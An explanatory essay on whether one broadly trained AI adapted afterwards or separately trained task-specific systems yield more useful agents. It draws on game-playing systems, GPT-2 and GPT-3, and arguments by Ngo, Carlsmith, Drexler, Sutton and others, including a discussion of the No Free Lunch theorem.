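# One general AI specialised afterwards, or separate training for each task: which path yields more useful agents

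## The question and its history

Developers can train a separate artificial intelligence (AI) system for each task, using data from that task, or train one system on a very wide range of material and then direct or adapt it to particular tasks. Until about 2018, most of the celebrated AI systems were trained for a single task. The large language models of the 2020s, which learn to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, came from the second approach. People who plan for advanced AI have made different forecasts about which approach will produce more useful agents. An agent here is any system that carries out tasks, such as playing chess or filing tax returns.

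A firm that wants an AI accountant could train a new model only on ledgers, invoices, tax returns and audit reports. It could instead take a general model, one that many people use for unrelated work, and train it further on the same records. Or it could leave the general model as it is and give it written instructions, with the firm's chart of accounts and two invoices that show how the firm codes travel costs, and ask it to code the rest.

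Developers who take the task-by-task path train a separate system for each task or narrow domain, such as a new model trained only on accounting. The general-first path starts with one broadly trained system, which developers then adapt or instruct to do particular work.

Two kinds of model can be called specialists, and a vendor might sell both under the same name. A purpose-built specialist is trained from scratch for one domain, while an adapted specialist is a general model given further training on one domain. If an adapted accounting model makes fewer errors than the general model it came from, the extra training helped, but this doesn't show that the general model was unnecessary, and the result counts in favour of the general-first path. Evidence for the task-by-task path has to come from purpose-built specialists that beat general models or the specialists adapted from them.

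### How a general model becomes an accountant

General-purpose pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model begins as a network whose parameters are random numbers. A training program shows it some text, has it guess the next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. The program repeats this across a vast and varied collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next.

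Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as invoices labelled with the correct account code. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. That is a lot of invoices for a small firm, though far less data than pretraining requires.

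The general-first path makes economic sense only if there is transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. If training on contracts, textbooks and computer code makes a model better at reconciling ledgers, the broader training was worth paying for. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes the model worse at another.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The firm might have a large general model assign accounting codes to a million invoices, then train a small, cheap model on the answers. The small model would be trained only on accounting data and would look like a purpose-built specialist. But its skill would have come from the general model, so for this question it belongs with the general-first path.

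### What "more useful" can mean

The simplest measure of usefulness is quality at equal cost. If one model codes invoices slightly better than another at fifty times the price, a buyer cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Cost has to include training as well as running the model. A purpose-built model may be cheap to run on each invoice but still be poor value for a firm with too few invoices to justify the cost of training it.

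An agent can be judged separately on the range of tasks it can do and on how quickly it can take on a new one. An accountant also writes to clients, reads leases and answers questions from the sales team, and a model that codes invoices very well may do none of this. When the tax rules change, someone has to collect new examples and retrain a purpose-built model, whereas a general model may need only a new paragraph of instructions, provided it can follow them.

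Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave an overlapping list when Filan asked him about general intelligence in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo named the abilities to cope with a wide range of environments, to pick up a task from a couple of demonstrations, and to act coherently over days, weeks or months. Long jobs can count as part of range, since closing a year's books is one of the tasks an accountant may or may not be able to do. Ngo thought the three abilities are connected. In a narrow domain a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but wide variety, scarce data or a long time span each require a system that gets "more out of less".

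The same two systems can rank differently on these measures. A payments company that processes ten million near-identical invoices a month cares mostly about quality per unit of cost, and a purpose-built specialist could be its best choice. A small practice with varied work cares about range and speed. A forecast that one path will produce more useful agents therefore needs to specify the mix of work.

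### One task, one system

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had software and hardware built specifically for chess. It judged positions with an evaluation function of more than 8,000 chess features. It ran on 480 custom chess chips, which provided most of its computing power, according to Hsu (1999) in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. Later chess programs kept the same general design. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, observed that adapting such programs to other problems takes significant human effort.

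The next generation of systems changed what was specific to the task. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described an agent that played Atari video games from the raw screen image, using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score. A neural network estimated from the pixels how much future score each possible action would bring, and corrected its estimates as the game went on. The network design, learning procedure and settings were the same for every game. The method beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional human tester's score on 29. It did badly on games that demand longer planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

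Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented the Atari result as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". That phrase fairly describes the method, but not any of the trained networks. Mnih and colleagues used the same method to train a separate network for each of 49 Atari games, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for one game could not play another well.

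Repeating the method for each new game also took a lot of training. Each network trained on about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester had around two hours of practice per game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up with a very similar set-up, reports roughly a week of training per game on a single graphics processor. At that rate, all 49 games take about 49 processor-weeks, and a fiftieth would take another week because nothing in the trained networks carries over to it. The researchers did use the same settings for every game, having chosen them through informal trials on five.

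AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a technique that depended on the symmetry of Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored, so DeepMind could turn every training position into eight. Its successor, AlphaZero, did not use such game-specific techniques. Silver and colleagues gave it only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it learned by playing itself, with almost identical settings for all three games. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. The algorithm was very general for board games, but the team still trained a separate instance for each game.

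DeepMind took this further with StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which each player commands one of three alien or human "races". *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the system ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server. Training began with imitation of human games, which alone produced an agent better than 84 per cent of active players. It continued in a league of agents, some of which were there only to expose the weaknesses of the others. During this second stage, DeepMind used a form of distillation to keep the agents close to human strategies, so that they would not settle into a narrow style and forget others. Even for this single game, the finished AlphaStar used three separate networks, one for each race. When DeepMind wrote of applying the work to other domains, it expected the methods to transfer, rather than the trained networks.

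Language research followed a similar pattern. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the dominant procedure as collecting examples of correct behaviour on one task, training a system to imitate them, and testing it on further examples of the same kind. This produced good systems of the kind they called "narrow experts", but these often behaved erratically when the inputs changed. Most earlier language models had also been trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction.

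By then, tasks had begun to share some training. Brown and colleagues describe how researchers first reused numerical representations of single words, then representations of words in context, and by 2018 whole pretrained networks, which they fine-tuned for each task. These fine-tuned networks were adapted specialists, so part of language research was already on the general-first path before the systems that made it famous. Each new task still needed its own labelled dataset.

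### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-2 to try to do without a separate training dataset for each task. They reasoned that for a system learning to do tasks in general, each dataset with its own objective is only one example, and learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples. The two most ambitious multitask projects at the time had used 10 and 17 such datasets, and building thousands by hand was impractical.

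The web, though, already contains tasks together with their answers. An article quotes a French remark and gives the English in brackets; a forum post asks a question and the next one answers it. To predict such text well, a model must translate or answer questions. Radford and colleagues describe a single-task system as estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input, whereas a general system must estimate p(output | input, task), because the same article could call for a summary or a translation. Since people can state the task in words, it can be part of the text, and in principle a model needs only to learn to predict the next word. In the researchers' early trials, however, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples.

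Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, on about eight million web documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved. Without further training it set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. Those datasets mostly test word prediction, which GPT-2 had been trained to do, on unfamiliar text, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. On other tasks the results were uneven. GPT-2 scored 55 on a test of conversational reading comprehension where humans score 89, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 labelled examples. It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions, against 30 to 50 per cent for systems that could look things up. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 produced a summary that scored barely above three sentences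 picked at random. Without that hint the score fell by 6.4 points, which was perhaps the more interesting finding, because it showed that a few characters of text had worked as an instruction. In 2019 the researchers judged that, for practical purposes, using the model without further training was "still far from use-able".

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it without changing any parameters. They gave it a written instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), or an instruction with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On the reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 from the instruction alone and 85.0 with examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 per cent with no examples and 71.2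 per cent with many. The second score was the best then recorded for any system answering without reference documents, including fine-tuned systems.

GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension sets. Its few-shot results generally trailed those of the best fine-tuned models. Test questions might also have leaked into the web text used for training. Brown and colleagues found that this had little effect on most datasets, and they withheld or flagged the results where they suspected a larger one. But they had also trained a series of smaller models, and the benefit from examples in the input often grew with model size. This suggested that even larger models would be better at learning a task from such examples.

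The biggest change was in the time needed to take on a new task. Where GPT-3 was good enough, a paragraph of text replaced the thousands of labelled examples that once had to be collected. Brown and colleagues also doubted whether the specialists' scores reflected their real ability. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so a human-level benchmark result may exaggerate how well the model does the underlying task. Any specialist's lead on a test that closely resembles its training data should therefore be treated with some caution.

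Brown and colleagues left the fine-tuning of GPT-3 to later work, so their results did not settle whether a firm should instruct a general model or adapt it. They placed fine-tuning, few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot use on a single scale, according to how much task-specific data each needs. The firm's adapted accountant needs the most, and its instructed accountant needs much less. A model trained only on accounting falls outside the scale, since every setting starts from a pretrained model.

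### A matter of degree

Ngo makes a closely related distinction between agents that do well at tasks because they were optimised for each one, and agents that can handle new tasks with little or no specific training because they generalise from earlier experience. He expects generalisation to matter most for work such as running a company, while Eric Drexler, who foresees a large collection of bounded "AI services", expects training for particular tasks to achieve a great deal. Ngo also holds that the two approaches lie on a spectrum, because the boundaries between tasks are often arbitrary.

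Ngo's example is AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself and then had to face humans, who use different strategies and styles. (The matches that Silver and colleagues reported were against other programs, but the same point applies.) One could say that AlphaZero learned a single task, chess, or that it generalised from beating a copy of itself to beating a different opponent. Either way, the two are very similar, so it had to generalise only slightly. Ngo contrasts this with the many economically important tasks that he expects AI systems to do well mainly by generalising from experience with very different tasks.

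Accounting is also hard to divide into separate tasks. A model trained only on accounting records still learns to code invoices, reconcile bank statements and spot duplicate payments, and learning each task may help it with the others. Heavy enough fine-tuning can also make a specialised model very different from the general model it started as. Systems along the spectrum differ in how closely their training matches the work their owners give them. The gap is very small for AlphaZero, somewhat larger for an accounting model given a new kind of lease, and largest for a model trained on web text and then given a ledger with two lines of instructions.

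## The case for building a general system first

The main argument for the general-first path starts from a shortage of data:

1. Many valuable tasks come with little training data.
2. Training a system directly on a task takes a lot of data.
3. A system that could learn a new task from little data would get round the shortage.
4. Broad training on other tasks, where data are plentiful, can produce such a system.
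5. So the general-first path will reach the data-poor tasks sooner.

There is good evidence that direct training needs a lot of data. The Atari agents trained on each game for hundreds of times as long as the human tester practised. Brown and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a language model requires a new large dataset for every task, and that these are hard to collect for many useful tasks, from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story. A person can usually make a reasonable attempt at such a task after a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

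It is much less certain how many valuable tasks lack data and whether broad training produces systems that learn quickly. Most of the disagreement is about these two questions.

### The chief executive

Ngo made this argument in 2020, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 as his main examples. He compared the task-by-task path to how we use electricity. Electricity is powerful and general, but someone still has to design a way of applying it to each task. Similarly, the learning method behind the Atari agents was general but had to be applied to each game separately.

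Ngo expected separate training for each task to achieve a lot wherever developers can gather enough data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the general approach did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

His example of a job it would struggle with is running a company, which involves setting its direction, hiring people and writing speeches. Doing any of this well depends on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its rivals, its relations with governments, and how all of these will change over decades. DeepMind could generate as many games of Go as it liked because a computer can simulate the rules exactly, but nobody can write a comparable simulator for the business world.

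Real chief executives are also too few to learn from. Ngo notes that reinforcement learning often takes billions of training steps even on much simpler tasks. If a thousand chief executives each made one major decision a month for thirty years, a developer would have 360,000 examples, and the results of many would have taken years to appear.

Ngo thought a "herculean" effort, helped by other specialised systems, might directly train an AI to run a company, but he expected developers to build a general system that could do the job long before then. They would train it on tasks with plenty of data, which might look nothing like running a company. For instance, an agent that learned to follow instructions in a simulated world might pick up skills in planning and learning, and apply them to a real firm with little further training. He thought roughly the same was true of the work of entrepreneurs,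 policymakers and the scientists who change the direction of their fields.

### A general system as the cheapest way to make a specialist

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses a version of this argument to address whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best humans at powerful kinds of work, such as science or military strategy, and that plan their actions using a broad understanding of the world. One of his reasons for thinking they will is that most useful tasks may lack large datasets, so the best way to automate a wide range of them may be to create systems that learn new tasks from very little data. Developers might get such systems by training planners with a broad picture of how the world works, then fine-tuning them on specific tasks.

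Carlsmith explains this kind of incentive with tables. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a firm may want a system that does its accounts and nothing else. If the cheapest way to make a good one is to train a general system and fine-tune it, the firm will get a fine-tuned general system whether or not it cares about generality. So a market full of specialised products would be consistent with Carlsmith's argument.

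He says only that the argument "may be" right. He credits Ngo with suggesting it in conversation, so the two versions shouldn't count as independent support.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the usefulness of planning. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions for their likely effects, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error, and he expects people to want systems that can do this. He writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. This reason only partly supports the general-first path, though, because narrow systems can plan too, and Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as a planner. AlphaGo models only the Go board, so in his account it lacks "strategic awareness", a model of the world broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power in it.

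### Dividing a job into tasks

Whether a job lacks training data depends partly on how one divides it up. Carlsmith describes how several systems could together do a chief executive's planning. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another writes plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into smaller jobs for further systems. No single system has to do the whole job. Developers might find plenty of data for some of the parts, since they can pay human judges to rate more plans.

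Ngo's example is still hard for this design. Predicting a plan's effect on long-term earnings requires information about the industry, competitors, governments and the coming decades, and the lack of that information is what made the whole job hard to train for. Dividing the job moves most of the shortage into the component that makes this prediction. Hiring has the same problem on a smaller scale. A model trained on a million job applications could learn which candidates tend to win promotion, but its training data would not show that this particular firm plans to leave the market next year.

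People have a poor record of judging which tasks need generality. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the premise that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges", including chess, while being far less general than people had expected. Carlsmith is similarly wary of inferring that an AI system will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He notes that one might have expected StarCraft to require high-level planning, but it is unclear whether AlphaStar plans in that sense.

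Some jobs that now seem to need a general system may therefore not need one. Ngo's argument could still hold as long as a few valuable jobs do, but it would then matter less to a forecast about useful agents overall.

### Whether broad training produces fast learners

The claim that broad training can produce a system that learns new tasks quickly is an empirical bet. When Ngo wrote, the best evidence for it was GPT-3. Brown and colleagues describe the model's training as "meta-learning" with two loops. In the slow outer loop, pretraining changes the model's parameters and builds a wide range of skills. In the fast inner loop, the model uses those skills to pick up a task from the instructions and examples in its input, without changing its parameters.

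The larger models tended to gain more from examples. In one test, GPT-3 and its smaller relatives had to remove random symbols from a word, and the larger models' accuracy rose more steeply with each added example. This is roughly what one would expect if broad training at larger scale produces better learners.

This result could also arise if larger models are better at recognising tasks they have already met. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model in these tests learns a task afresh or recognises a pattern from its training. The difference matters a great deal for the chief executive. A model may have seen thousands of translations on the web, so two examples may be enough for it to recognise the task, but it can't have seen examples of how to run a firm in an industry that didn't exist when it was trained. In another of the researchers' tests, GPT-3 had some success using new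 words in a sentence after seeing each defined once. That is harder to explain as recognition, although a new word is a small thing to learn.

Ngo set out his own doubts in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, also from 2020. He contrasts an "easy paths hypothesis", in which many training environments lead readily to general intelligence, with a "hard paths hypothesis", in which few do. Training improves a network in small steps, each of which raises its score on the training tasks. A generally intelligent network might get the best score, but training can still miss it if narrow tricks offer an easier improvement at each step.

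The history of game-playing AI gives some support to the hard paths hypothesis. People once thought chess required general intelligence, but training on chess, Go and StarCraft produced systems that were good only at those games. Training on many tasks should help, but developers cannot cover anything close to the full variety they want a general system to handle. They also cannot directly reward a network for doing well on tasks outside its training. They can use regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from memorising its training data, but Ngo thought nobody yet understood how much this would help a network generalise to new kinds of task.

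In the comments on the post, Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking the choice of environment matters less than he had believed, but he wasn't fully persuaded. GPT-3 did well at language while arguably being unable to reason, which he took as a weaker version of the evidence from Deep Blue and AlphaGo. He found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before producing a model that could reason.

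Five years later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told his guest in *Richard Sutton* that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result makes it hard to maintain that a system which starts from text prediction will never reason well. It doesn't show that text prediction is enough by itself, because developers had added reinforcement learning to those models.

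### Evolution and childhood

Human beings are Ngo's main evidence that broad training can work. As he describes it, evolution "trained" humans to learn quickly, use their senses and bodies, and deal with one another. During childhood, they then refine those skills and learn language and a great deal about modern society. Almost none of this training involves the tasks adults do for a living. People can run companies because they reuse skills they acquired for other purposes, including abstraction, which lets them find common structure in different situations.

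Ngo points out that the human example is subject to a selection effect. Only a generally intelligent species can ask how general intelligence arises, so any species that asks will find that its own environment was good enough to produce it, however rare such environments are. The human example shows that broad training can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

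Ngo uses a thought experiment to explore how often general intelligence would evolve. He imagines giving another species a brain with as many neurons as ours, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting the brain evolve for a hundred million years while the body stays fixed. He expects that most species would gain narrow skills suited to their surroundings but would never do advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary for language to be of much use, and others lack the hands for complex tools. Humans had large social groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If general intelligence depended on having all of these together, it may be difficult to design a training environment that produces it.

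Developers have some advantages over evolution. One commenter on Ngo's post observed that language poses a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, because speech is useful only when others can already understand it. A model that learns from human writing has language available from the start. Ngo accepted this point and edited the post. He had also argued that developers could simulate most of the other possible ingredients, such as competition between social animals. That is plausible for the ingredients people have thought of, but there may be others, since Ngo concedes that our understanding of human evolution is very incomplete.

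Another problem with the analogy is that people get far more out of their training than current models do. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-3's creators, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*). A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. Sutskever sees some resemblance between pretraining and both evolution and childhood, but he doubts that pretraining has a true human counterpart.

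Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first student to an even greater degree.

Sutskever thinks evolution may have supplied much of what people need for sight and movement, which would explain part of their advantage over models. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He infers that humans may have a better way of learning. If so, our adaptability may not come from the breadth of our past training, and ever broader training might not make a model adaptable either. One could reply that evolution produced this better way of learning too,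 and that broad training might produce something similar inside a network, which is much what Brown and colleagues hoped for from meta-learning.

Sutskever also says that humans are not artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the usual sense of a system that can already do everything. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they keep learning. The advanced system he imagines is like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. This is still the general-first path, but the system would do much of its specialised learning on the job.

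### The Bitter Lesson

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019), in support of large general models. Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years methods that can use much more of it outperform systems carefully built around human knowledge. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. Researchers tend to build in human knowledge because they work as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves few other ways to improve a system.

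Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Vision researchers began with systems that looked for edges and simple shapes, and later replaced these with neural networks that learn what to look for. Deep Blue relied on massive search, as Sutton says, but its designers also gave it thousands of hand-chosen chess features, so it supports his case less clearly than he suggests.

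The winning method in each of these examples was general, but none of them produced a general model, since each system only played one game, transcribed speech or recognised images. Sutton contrasts computation with built-in human knowledge, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks read the essay the same way in his reply a week later, *A Better Lesson*. A developer who trains a separate system for each task can therefore accept the whole essay. AlphaZero follows Sutton's advice about as closely as any system could, and DeepMind still trained a separate copy for each game.

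For tasks that nobody can simulate, Sutton's lesson supports training a general system first, but only because of the data shortage that Ngo began with. A learning system can make good use of more computation only while it has something left to learn from. AlphaZero never runs out of data, because it creates new games by playing itself. A model trained only on one firm's ledgers runs out quickly, and after that a bigger computer doesn't help much. Pooling text from every subject gives a model far more to learn from, so developers can put far more computation to use.

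Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. He told Patel that they use computation on a huge scale but also rely on putting in lots of human knowledge, and that the internet holds only so much text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that researchers get locked into it. Besides this argument from precedent, he said that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one output better than another, and what it has absorbed from text cannot serve as prior knowledge for experience to check. Patel pointed out that developers already give such models goals, such as solving mathematics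 problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to learn from the world what its actions will bring about. Later in the conversation, he called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not apply to the next seventy.

Sutton does not prefer separate systems for separate tasks either. When Patel brought up MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also needed separate training for each game, Sutton replied that its makers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari are just different situations in it.

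He wants agents that never stop learning, and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He argues from what he calls the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients like. On this view, a model that stops learning when its developers release it will fall short, whether it is general or built for a single job such as accounting.

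## The case for specialised systems

There are two arguments for specialised systems, and they have little in common. Eric Drexler argues from how companies develop and sell AI. Four researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue from the limits that finite resources place on any learner.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that AI companies sell services, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. In his model, a service does a bounded job with a limited amount of time and computing power. Much of the writing about advanced AI at that time concerned a single agent that would keep improving itself until it could do almost anything. Drexler expected the same abilities to arrive as a growing collection of services, which would leave little practical reason to build such an agent. His argument has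 five steps:

1. Advances in AI will let developers automate all human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let developers automate all of AI research and development.
4. Automated research and development can supply a new service whenever someone wants one.
5. So it can provide general capability without a general agent.

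On this account, the development process is the general part. A firm that wants an AI accountant would describe the job to a set of development services. These would ask for clarification, suggest a design, build the system from existing components, train and test it, and keep upgrading it after deployment. The finished accountant would not need to know how to build AI systems.

Developing a system separately from using it has practical advantages. The makers of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, and send the improved driving system to every car. For broader jobs, developers combine components. A car that talks to its passengers needs components for vision, planning and speech recognition, and Drexler expects developers to build much larger systems, such as one that designs and manages space transport, the same way.

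The conclusion that AI will automate AI research follows from Drexler's premises, but he makes no assumption about which tasks will be automated first or how quickly. The order matters a great deal for choosing between the two paths, because if a general model learns to do AI research before a collection of specialised tools has automated it, the automation will have come from the general-first path. Drexler's examples from 2017 were narrow. In one, a program used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs, but people still had to define the range of designs it searched.

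The data shortage Ngo describes is also a problem for the claim that automated development can supply any service on demand. If someone ordered an AI chief executive, the development services would have the same few hundred thousand decisions to learn from as anyone else. They might overcome this by first building a system that learns new tasks from very little data, but that would mean taking the general-first path.

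Drexler defines "comprehensive" services to be as broad as the "general" in AGI, and he includes the service of coordinating all the others behind a single interface. This makes it hard to refute him by naming a job that services can't do, but critics can dispute whether a collection of bounded services would do the same jobs as well and as cheaply as a unified system.

### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo doubted that services could keep up with unified agents at the hardest work. But he agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do.

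His main reason was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his post, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays.

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the rest, not to modules themselves. Developers were already getting better results by training systems end to end, which adjusts every part at once to improve the final output, than by designing the parts separately.

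He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. An accounting service and a legal service would both have to read contracts and follow a client's instructions, so it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities once. A shared system that could learn new tasks as fast as people do would be even more efficient, because its owner would not have to keep retraining it. Such a system would no longer be a bounded service in Drexler's sense. Progress in language models has since supported this objection. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month later, and within two years GPT-3 was translating and answering questions with a single set of parameters.

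Specialised services also have to be coordinated. If a company wants its services to launch a product together, some overseer has to know what each service can do, predict how customers and competitors will react, and adjust the plan for months. Ngo thought this would take superhuman planning and a broad understanding of the world, which are much of what people mean by a general agent. Ngo anticipated that Drexler might reply that the overseer would also consist of bounded services, and said the disagreement would then be about how competitive such a division is. That is an empirical question, and neither had much evidence on it in 2019.

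Some of Ngo's other reasons were weaker. He cited humans, our only example of general intelligence, as a reason to expect an agent with open-ended goals, but evolution and engineering work under very different constraints. He also expected researchers to be biased towards building agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. That may be true, but it doesn't affect which systems would be more useful.

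### Drexler after language models

Drexler returned to his model after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but he acknowledged that language models had turned out differently, as one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would be needlessly complex. He now thought language models had weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively, by showing how a single system can have a wide range of abilities. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and that someone would probably build them.

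He still thought his model fitted the facts well. Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and written instructions, which made the models cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. He expected the leading services to combine several models, and he knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of agents with narrower roles.

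Drexler kept his forecast of how companies would use AI but gave up much of his forecast of how they would train it. A general model adapted to do only accounting is a service in his sense, but it is also a product of the general-first path. He had left room for this in his original report, where he wrote that a translation service could benefit from training on very broad text and from deep knowledge of subjects such as history and chemistry. But his theory is so flexible that it rules out very little, since almost any commercial use of a general model counts as a service.

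### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialisation is a predictable result of limited resources, in AI as in biology and business, and that researchers should stop aiming for generality. They base much of their case on the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem.

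The theorem has several versions. David Wolpert's 1996 version is about learning from labelled examples. Each input in a finite set has one of two labels, and a learner is shown the correct labels for some of the inputs and tested on the others. If every possible labelling of the set counts equally, every learner has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on the unseen inputs. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that no classifier can do better than random guessing on this average.

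A small example shows why. A firm files each of three hotel bills, from Paris, Rome and Leeds, under "travel" or "stationery", so there are eight possible ways of filing them. A learner sees the codes for Paris and Rome and has to guess the code for Leeds. If both went under travel, a sensible learner guesses travel for Leeds and a perverse one guesses stationery. Two of the eight ways of filing fit what the learners have seen, and they differ only in the Leeds code, so each learner is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of Paris and Rome codes, so each learner is right in four of the eight cases.

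The reasoning works at any size. If *m* inputs are unseen, 2^*m* labellings fit the training data. For any unseen input, exactly half of these labellings give one label and half give the other, so whatever the learner guesses will be right in half of them.

In practice, the sensible learner would do much better, because hardly any firm that files two hotel bills under travel will file the next one under stationery. The theorem gives the firms that do the same weight as those that don't, so its average is a poor guide to real accounting.

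The theorem doesn't favour specialists on average either. A system built to code hotel bills also scores 50 per cent when averaged over all possible ways of filing them. The theorem does imply that a learner can beat chance on some problems only by doing worse than chance on others. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target. But if the problems people care about have a lot in common, one learner could fit all of them and do badly only on problems that don't arise in practice.

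In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems have a lot in common. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost certainly takes a program not much shorter than the list of results.

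Nearly all possible data resemble the coin flips. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can come from a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems from which nobody could learn anything. Real datasets are very different, and the researchers could compress the labels in most of the ones they tested to far below their original size.

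Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related in a way that neighbouring columns in a table are not. They performed well anyway, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to a general preference for simple rules. The researchers found a similar preference in GPT-3, which gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex number sequences, and even in untrained copies of GPT-2 with random parameters.

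They also consider the common belief that a person must examine each problem and pick a suitable learner for it. Suppose a program instead tried 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and kept the best. They calculate a probability above 99 per cent that this model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test examples, which limits how much of its score could be due to luck. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a model.

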